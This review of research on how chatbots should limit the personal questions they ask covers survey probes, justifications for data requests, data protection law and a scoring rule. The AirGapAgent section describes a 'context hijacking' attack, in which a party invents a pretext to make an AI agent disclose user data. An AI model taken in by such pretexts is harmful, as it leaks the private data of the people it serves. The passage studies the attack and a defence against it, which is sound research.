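People who completed the version with elaboration probes found it slightly harder and more frustrating, and were slightly less satisfied. Each effect was smaller than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a fifth of a point on a five-point scale). The true effect is probably larger, since people who quit the survey gave no ratings. Still, one open follow-up per question seems to do a survey little harm. Barari and colleagues recommend using such probes sparingly, particularly with people on phones.

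### Why a yes-or-no question costs less

An open probe leaves people to work out what the chatbot is still asking for, decide how much to tell it and type a reply. That is slow on a phone, which 65% of those who completed the survey were using. With a confirmation probe, the chatbot interprets the answer and the person only has to recognise whether it is right. Barari and colleagues cite earlier research that also found closed probes less mentally demanding than open ones. Much of this reduction in effort is lost when the chatbot guesses wrong, because the person has to find the right category in a list.

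The chatbot categorized 84.8% of respondents' jobs correctly, according to the respondents. This figure counts failures to find a category as errors. When the chatbot did propose a category, 91.8% of respondents accepted it.

Respondents may have agreed too readily with the categories the chatbot proposed. Independent coders who checked a sample of 100 job answers accepted only 77.9% of its categories, and they also accepted fewer than respondents did on most of the other questions. Barari and colleagues attribute this gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Saying yes is polite and is the quickest way to reach the next question, so a confirmation probe is easy to answer partly because people can agree without thinking carefully.

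People do not always disclose less when a question is easier to answer, either. Confirming that she does "office and administrative work" would reveal nothing new about the payroll manager, because her job title is already more precise. But if a chatbot had worked out her employer from other remarks and asked her to confirm it, a "yes" would reveal as much as typing the company's name.

### Twenty replies and no clear end

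The NORC experiment capped the number of probes, so it could not show what happens when a chatbot keeps asking. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* comes closer to showing this. Its researchers paid 64 Americans $3 each to discuss stress caused by technology with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Each person had three conversations, one about their own experiences, one about what might help, and one about a phone's "do not disturb" feature. The chatbot used only one type of probe with each person (descriptive, idiographic, clarifying or explanatory) and kept asking until the person typed "goodbye".

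The participants sent 1,287 replies to the chatbot's probes, about 20 each. Their payment was fixed, so they had no financial reason to write so many. Thirty-three said the conversational format and follow-ups had helped them answer. Thirty-eight preferred the chatbot to ordinary open-ended survey questions, ten preferred the ordinary questions, and the rest had no preference.

Participants' replies fell from 581 in the first conversation to 422 in the second and 284 in the third. They may have grown tired, or they may have had less to say about a phone setting than about their own lives. Because the phone setting always came last, these two explanations can't be separated.

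People rated how intrusive the questions were on a seven-point scale, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the four types of probe (p = 0.231). With only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed any difference that wasn't fairly large. The test also compares the probes only with each other, so people could have found all four equally harmless or equally nosy.

Repetition was a clearer problem. All four types scored above the midpoint for repetitiveness, from 4.6 for clarifying probes to 6.3 for explanatory ones, a significant difference. Being asked "why?" after every answer soon becomes tiresome. Fifteen people mentioned repetition in their written comments. One said the questions were interesting a couple of times, but that the chatbot then returned to the same line of questioning.

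Two of the people who preferred ordinary survey questions said it was hard to know when to stop. People filling in a box on a form are finished when they have nothing more to write, but this chatbot answered every reply with another question, so each reply seemed to create more work. The participants could end the conversation with one word, but some may have felt that they hadn't said enough.

People can leave a conversation because they are bored or because the questions feel intrusive, and a count of drop-outs doesn't show which. The payroll manager's conversation was too short to bore her, and her chatbot asked a new question each time. She objected to the content of the questions.

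### Some people want more questions

*Dynamic Surveys*, a 2026 study, warns that personalised follow-ups can make a survey long enough to overwhelm people. But other studies have found users who wanted the chatbot to ask more, so designers cannot assume that fewer questions are always better.

*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* describes a chatbot that took 100 employees of a technology company through 11 questions about a stressful situation at work and asked for clarification when an answer was vague. The researchers had told participants to expect about 15 turns, and participants wrote 13 messages on average. One employee wanted a longer period of "getting to know each other" so that the chatbot could tailor its responses, but another said the exchange lasted "much longer than I cared for".

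The size of the problem seems to explain part of the disagreement. Complaints about length came particularly from people under less intense stress, such as one who said their "basic" problem did not need so many turns. Others objected when the chatbot asked for information they thought they had already given. A fixed number of questions would not suit both a complicated dispute and a minor annoyance.

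Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2025) found similar differences among 14 young people in India, aged 14 to 20, who used a mental health chatbot while acting out scenarios such as struggling to get into university. They generally liked the chatbot's many questions, which made it seem more personal than Google or ChatGPT, and three wanted more. One participant thought extra questions at the start would help it assess the situation. Another wanted comfort and found it stressful to be asked about things they had never considered.

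People who wanted more questions did not necessarily want to be identified. One participant said of such chatbots, "I wouldn't want it to ask what my name is." The person who found the probing stressful had once abandoned registration with another chatbot because it asked for a phone number. With these users, a chatbot could more safely ask several questions about exam pressure than one about their identity.

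People will also answer many questions when they badly need the result. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, a voice chatbot interviewed 30 patients at a memory clinic, some with a relative present. Its script covered about 30 topics, each with a main question and three or four possible follow-ups. Human specialists at the same clinic took 118 turns on average, compared with 49 to 66 for the two versions of the chatbot.

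Eleven of the 30 chatbot interviews ended early, but only two ended because the patient stopped over the time it was taking, each after more than an hour. The chatbot ended seven after mistaking something in the conversation for a request to finish, and staff ended the other two because the patients had appointments. Counting all 11 as refusals would badly underestimate how long patients were willing to continue.

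People's feelings about the length of a conversation may also change after it ends. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) compared shorter and longer surveys by an AI interviewer. Both versions got similar ratings during the call, but when a human interviewer phoned several days later, people who had taken the shorter survey viewed theirs more favourably. Only 24 people took part in that follow-up, so the difference is weak evidence.

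Chatbots can also probe too little. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that their voice chatbot asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of its 428 turns (4.9%). Far more turns merely acknowledged an answer. One student "didn't feel the need to delve deeper", and the chatbot ended one interview while the participant was still engaged. The researchers suggest that interviewers should be able to require a chatbot to probe at least twice on important topics; the NORC experiment allowed one probe.

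These findings are compatible because the studies had different goals. A survey that collects job categories can stop after one follow-up, but a researcher who wants to understand someone's experience may need several. People would not always choose to give what a researcher needs, though, and none of the researchers in these studies asked them beforehand how many questions they would accept.

### Following up on who someone is

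The subjects were also fairly mild. The NORC survey's questions about jobs came closest to the payroll manager's conversation, but its chatbot asked only one follow-up, about the type of work, and did not ask for an employer or a workplace. People's willingness to explain what a contractor does is weak evidence that they would name their employer.

Most participants had also agreed in advance to answer questions, many of them for money, and knew roughly what to expect. Someone who asks a chatbot about back pain has not agreed to an interview. The people who disliked the questions most are also the hardest to learn about. Nobody asked the 195 people who left the NORC survey why they had left, and the study of stressed employees could not count those who started and gave up.

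The follow-up questions that are most useful to researchers may also be the riskiest for the people who answer them. In the comparison of four types, requests to describe one particular occasion drew the best answers overall. A good account of an occasion tends to include places, dates and other people, and these details can identify the speaker. They made several of the scientists interviewed by Anthropic's chatbot easier to identify.

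None of these experiments varied only how far a chatbot pursued identifying details, and there may be no published trial that does. Zhan and colleagues' direct chatbots pressed people for their exact location, but they also differed from the other chatbots in other ways.

A trial could give everyone the payroll manager's conversation with two follow-up questions. The chatbot would ask one group about the pain, such as when it starts and what relieves it. It would ask a second group about their work, such as how long they sit and what kind of chair they use, and a third group for their company and office. Researchers could then compare the groups' ratings, false answers and departures after each question. If only the third group objected, limiting the chatbot to two follow-ups would not have helped the payroll manager.

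## Does it help to explain why the information is wanted?

The payroll manager's chatbot never told her why it wanted to know where she worked. If it had, she might have named her real office, or refused openly instead of inventing a town. A justification can show her that a question is relevant to her back, tell her what will happen to her answer, and give her grounds to refuse. How much it does depends on the wording. The chatbot could have put any of these before "What do you do?":

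| Reason | What the chatbot says |
|---|---|
| Empty | "To help me serve you better, please tell me a little about yourself." |
| Relevant | "Sitting all day and heavy lifting strain the back differently, so the right exercises depend on your work." |
| Full | The relevant reason, then "I'll use your answer only to choose exercises, and the company deletes this chat after 30 days." |

The empty reason would fit any question, including "Which office?", so it gives her nothing to judge. The relevant reason lets her judge whether the question applies to her. If her pain began when she fell off a ladder, she can reply that her job has nothing to do with it. With the full reason she can also object to the terms, perhaps because she doesn't want a company to keep a record of her health for even 30 days.

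If an explanation gives people good reason to refuse, some of them will. Researchers have mostly judged explanations by how many answers they produce, so an explanation that serves users well can look like a failure.

### Reasons that increased disclosure

Zimmer, Arsal and colleagues (2009), in *Knowing your customers*, compared asking for personal information with a statement tied to the question, with an unrelated statement, and with no statement. In one example that Themistocleous and colleagues quote, the health website WebMD explains that it "collects gender information since many medical issues are gender specific" before asking the user's gender. In another, people read that everyone should see a general practitioner at least once a year, and are then asked how long it has been since they saw a doctor.

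People's intention to disclose was more strongly linked to what they actually disclosed when the question came with a statement tied to it than when it came with an unrelated statement or none. The most natural interpretation is that people who were already willing to answer became more likely to do so, which is a narrower result than persuading people who would rather not answer. However, Themistocleous and colleagues also describe the tied statements as producing more disclosure overall, and their own DataACC experiment found a small gain from giving reasons.

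Both examples resemble the relevant reason, since neither mentions who will see the answer or how long they will keep it. The second is hardly a reason, because it is a statement of what people ought to do followed by a question about whether they have done it. That might tempt someone who last saw a doctor six years ago to lie.

*Privacy in Mobile Personalized Systems* (Knijnenburg, Kobsa and Saldamli, 2012) describes an experiment, published by Kobsa and Teltzrow in 2005, that gave people a fuller explanation. A website explained both its privacy practices and the benefits of personalisation where each was relevant. People were more willing to share their data, thought better of the site's privacy practices and bought considerably more. *Making Decisions about Privacy* (Knijnenburg and Kobsa, 2013) puts the increase in disclosure at about 8.3%.

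General assurances about privacy have had less consistent results. Knijnenburg and Kobsa cite a study of a location-based coupon service in which either a legal statement or a privacy seal (a badge from an outside certifier) increased disclosure. But in a marketing survey, the statement had only a marginal effect and the seal had no significant effect. At an online CD shop, neither made a difference.

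### An app that gave reasons and lost trust

Knijnenburg and colleagues expected justifications to help, but their experiment suggested the opposite. They recruited 491 adult smartphone users, who believed they were helping a company called Appy test a system for recommending phone apps. The fictional company's website made 31 requests, 12 for data that a phone could supply, such as location and calendar entries, and 19 for personal details such as age, hobbies and income. People clicked yes or no to the requests for phone data but typed in the personal details. One group saw only the requests, while four others also saw a message justifying them.

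| Message | Felt helped to decide | Trust in Appy | Satisfaction | Significant falls in disclosure (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations will be X% better for you | +0.90 | No clear change | −0.40 | 1 |
| X% of our users told us this | No clear change | No clear change | −0.44 | 2 |
| X% of our users got better recommendations by telling us | +0.77 | −0.41 | −0.66 | 3 |
| We can recommend apps that are (reason for the request) | +0.50 | −0.26 (borderline) | −0.29 (borderline) | 0 |

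The ratings are differences from the group that saw no message, in standard deviations. The last column covers four comparisons for each message, because each of two kinds of data was requested either first or second. Some of the falls in agreement were large. When Appy asked for phone data first, people who saw no message agreed to 75.8% of those requests, while people who saw any of the three messages with percentages agreed to 62% to 66%.

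Those percentages were random numbers between 5 and 95. One person might read that the recommendations would be 94% better if they gave a certain detail, and another might read that only 8% of users had given it. In separate interviews about the system, 11 of 17 people said they would take a low percentage as a reason to refuse, but only five mentioned a high one as a reason to agree.

Low percentages can't explain everything, because high ones did not raise disclosure either, and the plain explanation, which contained no percentage, still seemed to leave people slightly less trusting and less satisfied. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that people read any justification as a warning that answering may be riskier than it looked, since the company saw a need to defend the question.

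Such a warning can help the person who receives it. People who saw three of the four messages felt better able to weigh privacy against usefulness, even though they liked the system less. That result is disappointing for a company that wants data, but it would be good for users if the messages had correctly shown that disclosure wasn't worthwhile. Because the figures were invented, however, anyone who refused because of a low figure had been misled.

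The plain explanation was the only message that resembled the relevant reason, and the only one that never significantly reduced disclosure. The setting may also have made justifications look worse than they are. Appy was a mock-up that never recommended anything, so people had no sign that their answers were useful. It also gave reasons for one request after another, even when the purpose was obvious. The payroll manager stated her occupation without wondering why the chatbot had asked, and giving her a reason might only have made her wonder. But "Which company?" puzzled her, so an explanation there would at least have addressed a doubt she already had.

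The results appear in several publications, which should not count as independent confirmation because the 2013 article and Knijnenburg's dissertation, *A User-Tailored Approach to Privacy Decision Support* (2015), analyse the same experiment. In the dissertation, Knijnenburg also divides participants by gender and how much they disclosed, to find groups that justifications did help. Based on both disclosure and satisfaction, he recommends the plain explanation for women who disclosed little and the promise of better recommendations for men who disclosed a lot. He recommends no message for men who disclosed little or women who disclosed a lot.

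This is weak evidence for tailoring reasons to the user. The smallest group, men who disclosed little, had 73 members across ten versions of the website, or about seven per version. Users were also grouped by how much they disclosed, which the messages may have affected. A woman who withheld details because a message put her off would count as someone who discloses little. The advice for women who disclosed a lot also changed from the 2012 paper's preliminary analysis, which had favoured the promise of better recommendations.

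### When any mention of privacy makes people cautious

A full explanation includes how long the company will keep the answer, which reminds users of privacy even if the terms are good. In *Now that you mention it*, Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of such a reminder. In their study, 475 people each read one of three news extracts and then answered questions about themselves. The first extract described how Facebook made money from data about its users, the second how Dropbox and Microsoft had adopted a standard that protected customers' files, and the third the health benefits of wearable devices.

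| News extract | Gave first name | Gave email address |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable devices | 59% | 47% |
| Bad news about privacy | 47% | 33% |
| Good news about privacy | 45% | 31% |

Extracts reporting good news about privacy reduced disclosure as much as those reporting bad news. Marreiros and colleagues conclude that people's privacy concerns lie dormant until something draws attention to them. The extracts did not change the privacy attitudes people reported afterwards, or how many voted to donate £100 to a digital rights group instead of an anti-corruption charity.

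The reminder made people guard the details that could identify them directly, but it did not make them less cooperative across the board. Before asking for a name and an email address, the researchers asked 13 questions about matters such as income, debts and health, and 84% of participants answered all of them, with no significant difference between the extracts. People who had read about privacy also answered fewer of the more intrusive questions that came later. For example, 51% of those who read about wearable devices withheld the name of their first pet, a common password-recovery question, compared with 62% and 66% in the other two groups.

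If users of a health chatbot behaved the same way, the full reason would hardly affect their willingness to state an occupation but would make them more reluctant to name an employer, which would be sensible because an employer is much more identifying. The experiment is only a rough guide, though, since the extracts were about other companies. A statement about what will happen to the user's own answer might be more reassuring. Participants had also read at the start that the study was about online privacy, so the extracts must have served as a second reminder.

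The similar effects of good and bad news are a problem for honest operators. If users react to the mention of storage whatever the terms, a company that says it deletes chats after 30 days may collect fewer names than one that keeps them for ever and says nothing. Marreiros and colleagues similarly warn that more visible privacy practices could backfire on businesses that depend on personal data.

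### Reasons invented to get an answer

There is less evidence from LLM chatbots. Zhan and colleagues did not separately test the effect of giving reasons, and there may be no published trial comparing how chatbot users respond to the same question with and without a true reason for asking it.

Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*, studied how a chatbot can make a planned question seem natural by stating its connection to the conversation. Their chatbot has to find out a particular fact while discussing something the user enjoys, without changing the subject abruptly. The intended uses were benign, such as asking older people about their appetite during a casual chat and passing the answers to doctors who diagnose dementia.

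In one example, a chatbot talking about fishing has been instructed to find out whether the user is particular about audio equipment. It remarks that some people listen to music while they wait for a bite, then asks whether the user has high-end earphones, adding that it would be a pity to drop them in the sea. The user agrees to leave the "pricey stuff" at home, which answers the question. The remark about the sea is true and related to fishing, but the chatbot asked about earphones because of its instructions.

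Sato and colleagues tested whether such remarks help by having GPT-4o add an explanation to 34 abrupt questions that did not explain their connection to the topic. A second model, trained on human ratings of abruptness, classified 38% of the revised questions as no longer abrupt. The researchers built this approach into a new system, which prompts the model before each conversation to find a link between the topic and the question, state it, and then write the question. There are seven kinds of link. For example, the topic might be a cause of what the question is about, or the place where it happens.

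The researchers compared this system with two simpler ones, in 50 conversations each. It obtained the answer without an abrupt remark in 40% of conversations, compared with 16% and 18% for the others. It got answers less often, in 50% of conversations against 74% and 92%, but outside raters found nothing abrupt in 82% of its conversations, against 38% and 22%. The improvement can't be attributed to the stated links alone, because the system also led up to its questions with introductory remarks and discarded replies that seemed abrupt.

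The people in these conversations were playing characters with invented facts, so they had no privacy to protect, and the study does not show that real users would reveal more. But it does show how easily a designer can have a model generate reasons that make its questions seem relevant. Given the same instructions, a model could introduce "Which office?" by saying that some older offices have desks that are too low. This would look just like the relevant reason to the payroll manager, who could not tell from the wording whether the chatbot needed the answer to help her or its operator wanted it for something else.

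Promises about what will happen to an answer are just as easy to produce, and BlenderBot made them, as did Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot. A language model can generate such a promise without any information about the operator's databases. An operator that wants to use the full reason should write the part about storage itself and prevent the model from altering or adding to it.

### What makes an explanation honest

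An honest explanation gives the actual purpose of the question, not just a related fact. Someone could test the health chatbot's claim that it uses people's occupations to choose exercises by repeating the conversation with different occupations. If a payroll manager and a bricklayer get the same exercises, the claim was false. Leaving out a purpose can also mislead. If the company also sells job titles to advertisers, it is lying when it says it uses them only to choose exercises.

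The explanation should be specific enough for the user to disagree with it. "To help me serve you better" is too vague to dispute, but the payroll manager could disagree that her exercises depend on her work. A specific explanation can still be a single sentence, and the chatbot could offer more detail to anyone who asks.

The explanation also has to come before the user answers. Few people read privacy policies, whatever the law requires them to contain, and the payroll manager can't take back her employer's name once she has typed it. An explanation given afterwards can only reassure her or make her regret answering.

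Finally, the user must be able to refuse without a penalty. A chatbot may still have to give more general advice if, for example, it doesn't know someone's job. An honest chatbot would say so without exaggerating the loss. Appy did exaggerate it, by attaching random percentages to its promises. An easy way to refuse may also reduce lying. Marreiros and colleagues let people choose "prefer not to say" or leave their name and email address blank, and the ages and genders they gave matched the recruitment website's records in at least 97% of cases. However, people had little reason to lie about such fairly harmless facts.

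The full reason therefore needs one more sentence, such as "You can skip this, and I'll suggest exercises that suit most people." With that addition, the chatbot could honestly justify asking the payroll manager what she does, but not which office she works in, because the office wouldn't change her exercises.

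## How can a chatbot decide what to ask and when to stop?

European data protection law distinguishes between information a service needs and information its operator would like to have, but it leaves the operator to apply that distinction to individual questions. A designer can do so by having the chatbot ask a question only if the answer should help the user more than the question burdens her.

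### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations that handle personal data about people in the EU. Two of the principles in Article 5 apply directly to questioning. Purpose limitation allows an organisation to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and bars it from later using the data in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

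If the purpose is advice on back pain, asking the payroll manager how long she sits each day clearly passes this test, but asking who employs her does not. Nissenbaum objects that the company could get round this by adding a second purpose. It would have to tell her about that purpose, though. Article 13 requires an organisation to tell people, when it collects data from them, what the data are for, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. It must also say whether they are obliged to answer and what may happen if they don't. However, a single notice at the start of the conversation can cover all of this.

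Article 9 forbids organisations to process special categories of data, including health data, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The payroll manager's first message, about her aching back, contains health data, but her employer's name on its own does not fall into a special category. The law therefore protects the fact she volunteered more strictly than the ones that made her uneasy.

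The EU adopted these rules in 2016, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of them, including Articles 9 and 13. Leschanowsky, Popp and Peters (2023), in *Privacy Strategies for Conversational AI*, note that California has also adopted data minimisation, and that California, Virginia and China give people a right to have their data deleted, though in China only under certain conditions.

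A legal test of necessity gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it offers limited guidance in a conversation. Ten questions might all be relevant to back pain, but the payroll manager would still be tired of them by the sixth.

### Developers' rules for their models

Many companies build their chatbots on another company's model, so the model developer's rules matter too. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revised public description of how the company wants its models to behave, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,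 choose and act for themselves.

A model that followed professional norms would have a reason to ask about back pain the way a physiotherapist does. The revised Spec also has a subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A chatbot that used them could ask fewer questions, since it might already know, for example, that someone sits all day. But it could also unsettle people who had forgotten telling it, as the flossing chatbot did when it quoted users' earlier words.

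These values are too general to determine how specific a question should be. Newsroom America also reports that companies building on OpenAI's models direct their own applications within the limits OpenAI sets. Those companies therefore decide much of what their chatbots ask.

### Weighing each question

The rule can be written as a comparison. Ask for item *i* at detail level *d* only if:

expected improvement(*i*, *d*) > sensitivity(*i*, *d*) + burden of one more question

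The item is a fact, such as where someone works, and the detail level is how precisely the chatbot wants to know it (the country, the town or the office). All three terms need a common scale, which will be somewhat artificial but forces a designer to say how much a question is worth.

**Expected improvement** is how much better the help should become, averaged over the answers the user might give. Knijnenburg calculates something close to this in his dissertation. For each possible answer, he multiplies its probability by how much it would change the system's recommendations, then adds the results. If every answer leads to the same advice, the question scores zero. The calculation should count only what the chatbot doesn't already know, so once the payroll manager has said that she sits all day, her job title adds little. A designer must also check that the new advice is better, because the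 calculation measures only how much the advice changes.

A question's **sensitivity** score has to cover both how uncomfortable the question makes people and how much harm the answer could do. Knijnenburg estimated sensitivity from how often earlier users had declined each question, which is a better guide to discomfort than to harm. He acknowledges that people may decline partly because they see little use in a question, and suggests expert opinion as one alternative. Experts are especially necessary for details that could identify someone, because people are poor at noticing what gives them away. The score should also rise during the conversation, since an employer's name reveals more about someone who has already given an unusual job title.

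**Burden** is the time and effort of answering. It should increase with each question, because patience runs out.

The choice of weights matters as much as the formula. An operator that profits from personal data has a motive to rate its questions as useful and harmless. Knijnenburg recognises this conflict of interest, and thinks software that adjusts privacy to the user works mainly when the service controlling it is separate from whoever receives the data. For a health chatbot, clinicians could estimate how much each question helps, privacy specialists could estimate how sensitive it is, and surveys could show which questions users mind. Each user should also be able to raise a sensitivity weight, for example by telling the chatbot not to ask about her work.

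### A worked example: asking for a raise

Suppose the payroll manager asks a different chatbot how to negotiate a higher salary. It first gives advice that suits almost anyone, such as gathering evidence of her results and finding out what similar jobs pay. It then offers more specific advice if she answers up to four short questions, any of which she can skip.

The weights below are invented. The burden is 1 point for the first question and rises by half a point each time.

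| Possible question | Expected improvement | Sensitivity | Burden | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sector do you work in? | 6 | 1 | 1 | Yes (6 > 2) |
| Are you junior, experienced or a manager? | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes (5 > 2.5) |
| What do you earn, to the nearest £10,000? | 6 | 3 | 2 | Yes (6 > 5) |
| What do you earn exactly? (instead of the question above) | 6.3 | 5 | 2 | No (6.3 < 7) |
| Does your employer publish its pay scales? | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes (3.2 > 3) |
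| Which company do you work for? (instead of the question above) | 3.2 | 5 | 2.5 | No (3.2 < 7.5) |
| Which town do you work in? | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | No (2.5 < 5) |

The chatbot asks four questions and stops because no other question on its list is worth asking. The user's sector and seniority are clearly worth asking about, but her exact salary isn't, because it would improve the advice only slightly more than a rounded figure would.

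The chatbot shouldn't ask for the employer's name even as its first question, when the burden is lowest, because the expected improvement is still smaller than the burden (3.2 < 6). The 3.2 assumes that 40% of employers publish their pay scales and that using the scale would improve the advice by 8 points (0.4 × 8 = 3.2). The chatbot can provide the same benefit without the name by asking whether her employer publishes a scale, which is a tenth as sensitive, and telling her to look up her own grade if it does.

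The question about the company's name could pass in another setting. If a trade union ran the chatbot and had negotiated pay with her employer, knowing the company might improve the advice by 9 points, which is more than the 7.5 required. The rule is easy to abuse. An operator that wanted a list of employers could set the sensitivity of the company's name at 0.5 instead of 5, and the question would pass by the same narrow margin as the one about pay scales. If operators published the weights, outsiders could at least object to them.

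### Testing an order based on usefulness and sensitivity

Knijnenburg tested a related procedure with a website called the Healthy Living Coach, which recommended ways to burn or avoid calories. It could ask 57 questions about the user, who was free to skip any of them or stop at any time. He considered ranking the questions by a simple formula:

priority = usefulness − α × sensitivity

Here α is the weight given to sensitivity. He rejected this formula partly because a very useful question could come early however sensitive it was. He set a threshold instead, and the adaptive version of the site worked as follows:

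1. Each question had a fixed sensitivity score, based on how often people in an earlier study had answered it.
2. The site estimated the user's willingness to disclose. It started from the average user, who answered about 90% of questions, and updated the estimate after every answer or skip.
3. It set a threshold below that estimate, so that the user would probably answer any question under it.
4. It asked the most useful question under the threshold, then recalculated how useful the others were.
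5. When no questions remained under the threshold, it asked the least sensitive of the rest.

The third step relies on a formula known as a Rasch model, in which the chance of an answer depends on the gap between the user's willingness (β) and the question's sensitivity (δ):

chance of an answer = e^(β − δ) / (1 + e^(β − δ))

Knijnenburg tried thresholds 1.5 and 2.5 points below β. The user should answer any question under the first threshold at least 81.8% of the time, and any question under the second at least 92.4% of the time.

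He randomly assigned 672 people to eight versions of the site. Two were adaptive, and two used a fixed threshold that put either 18 or 41 of the 57 questions in the first group. Three began with the most useful, the least sensitive or the most sensitive questions. The eighth asked nothing about the user but let people say directly which features of a recommendation mattered to them.

The adaptive versions were not among the best for any kind of user. Knijnenburg suggests that their thresholds changed as the site learned about each person, so it occasionally asked a sensitive question early. The fixed thresholds did better. People who knew a lot about healthy living did best with the higher one, and the lower one suited people with strong privacy concerns.

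People felt their privacy was most at risk when the most sensitive questions came first, and they also answered the smallest share of the questions they saw. This supports starting with mild questions, and the people in the study could leave whenever they liked, as a chatbot's users can. But starting with the mildest questions also drew out the most information overall, so an operator could use the same order to collect more than it needs.

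People found the version without personal questions easier to understand than any other version and felt it threatened their privacy the least. They also chose activities and diet changes that would burn or avoid the most calories, perhaps because no questions about themselves distracted them. A chatbot can similarly limit personal questions by asking directly for what it needs to know, instead of for a personal fact that hints at it. If a user has back pain, for example, "How many hours a day do you sit?" is more useful than "What do you do?", and the answer reveals less about the user.

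The experiment is a limited guide to when a chatbot should stop. The site kept asking, even into the sensitive questions, until the user chose to stop. Knijnenburg mentions that ending the requests at the threshold would give people a stronger guarantee, but he did not test this. His sensitivity scores also stayed the same whatever the user had already said, so the site ignored how answers combine to identify someone.

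### Separating the decision from the conversation

A chatbot that decides what to ask as it goes along can drift into irrelevant questions. Once the payroll manager mentions her chair, a question about her office may look relevant. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) propose a way to prevent a similar failure in AI agents that hold a user's data and deal with other parties on the user's behalf.

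One system stores the user's data as separate fields, such as name, phone number and dietary restrictions. The user sets a task, such as booking a restaurant, and one language model selects the fields that suit it. For a restaurant booking, these would include a nut allergy but not the rest of the user's medical history. A second model then talks to the restaurant and can see only the selected fields. Nothing the restaurant says can change the selection, because the first model made it before the conversation began. If the task changes, the system has to go back to the user.

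The researchers tested this on invented user profiles with an attack they call context hijacking, in which the other party makes up a situation that seems to justify sharing more. In one example, the other party claims the agent must reveal the user's details to save the Earth from an alien invasion. An ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra model protected 94% of the data that was inappropriate to share for the task, but only 45% under attack. With the two-model design, it protected 97% under the same attack.

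A questioning chatbot could use the design in reverse. One model would read the user's request and list the facts needed to help, and a second would hold the conversation but could ask only for facts on the list. For the payroll manager, the list might include her symptoms, past injuries and hours of sitting. This is an inference from the agent experiments, which tested single questions put to an agent. In those experiments the other party was the threat, whereas the payroll manager may need protection from the chatbot's own operator, which would write the instructions for both models. An agent that worked for her, answering the chatbot's questions and withholding details the chatbot didn't need, would be closer to the original design.

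### Turning the rule into limits

Few designers will score every possible question, but they can get most of the benefit by setting a few limits. The evidence is stronger for some of these limits than for others.

| Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Help first, then ask | Inferred. Users asked for it, but the trial of questioning styles did not isolate its effect. |
| Ask one question at a time | Inferred from complaints, and from students who answered only the first of several questions. |
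| Ask for broad categories | Partly tested. People accept vaguer wording when editing their answers, but that is different from being asked for less. |
| Use one probe per subject | Partly tested. The NORC experiment compared one follow-up with none, but not with two. |
| Don't repeat a question after a refusal | Inferred from people who objected when a chatbot pressed them for an exact location. |
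| Show where the questions end | Inferred from people who found it hard to know when to stop. |

A designer can't rely only on limiting the number of probes. "Which company?" was the first follow-up about the payroll manager's work, so a limit of one would have stopped only "Which office?", after she had already named her employer. Asking for broad categories would have prevented both questions.

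A chatbot also has to recognise a refusal, even one given as a vague answer or a change of subject. It can show where the questions end by saying how many remain, or that it has the information it needs.

A language model may break these limits even when told to follow them, as did the voice chatbot that kept asking several questions at once. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) used other models to check their interview chatbot. One checked that each message stayed on the subject and contained exactly one question, and could have the message rewritten if it didn't. Another decided when the chatbot had covered a subject and could move on. The researchers added these checks because the chatbot had skipped required follow-ups in early trials, so the second check was meant to make it ask enough. The same kind of check could also limit how much it asks.

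### Letting users edit what they said

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people would remove identifying details from their answers afterwards. Their chatbot interviewed 188 US adults about using AI in job interviews, beginning with their education and current job. Sixty-six people submitted the conversation as it stood, and 62 could edit it freely first. The other 60 could also edit freely, with a language model that underlined possible identifying details and offered to replace them with either a labelled blank or a vaguer phrase, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

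| | No editing | Free editing | AI-aided editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in identifying details after editing | – | +2.6% | −41.2% |
| Identifying details left per message | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Edits that removed identifying details | – | 19% | 95% |
| Answer quality (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

Letting people edit their answers freely did nothing to protect their privacy, though it evidently reassured them. They made only about two dozen edits in total, mostly to correct typing errors or add to their answers, and some of the additions made them more identifiable. Yet they felt about as much in control of their privacy as the people who had AI suggestions (3.92 versus 4.08 out of 5, not a significant difference).

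The suggestions worked much better, though the last comparison in the table's second row overstates their effect. Judging from the figures, the group with suggestions had only about 0.18 identifying details per message before editing, compared with about 0.25 in the other groups, so the 41.2% fall is the fairer measure. People who had revealed the most removed the smallest share. The quarter with the most identifying details cut them by 36% from an average of 13.3 each, which probably still left them with more than the quarter with the fewest had before editing (3.5).

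Answers were about as good with AI-aided editing as with no editing. Li and colleagues report no significant difference in quality between the groups, but their confidence intervals imply that the free-editing group scored significantly higher than the others. That group's few edits can hardly explain the higher scores, so chance or a difference between the groups is more likely.

Some people used the suggestions as a starting point. One changed the proposed "major city" to "Northern California", which was vaguer than the original "Bay area" but more informative than the suggestion. People seem capable of choosing a suitable level of detail once someone shows them they have a choice.

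Participants made most of their edits early in the conversation. Those given AI suggestions edited 47.6% of their messages about education, but hardly any about their attitudes to AI. If the chatbot had asked only for the level and field of their education, many of these edits would have been unnecessary.

Asking for less also protects people from the operator. Editing cannot do this, because the operator has received the answer and a language model has processed it before the user makes any changes. All the participants who could edit also agreed to give the researchers their original answers. Editing is more useful when other people will read the conversation later, but it may still leave ordinary clues, like those that identified speakers after software had masked every name.

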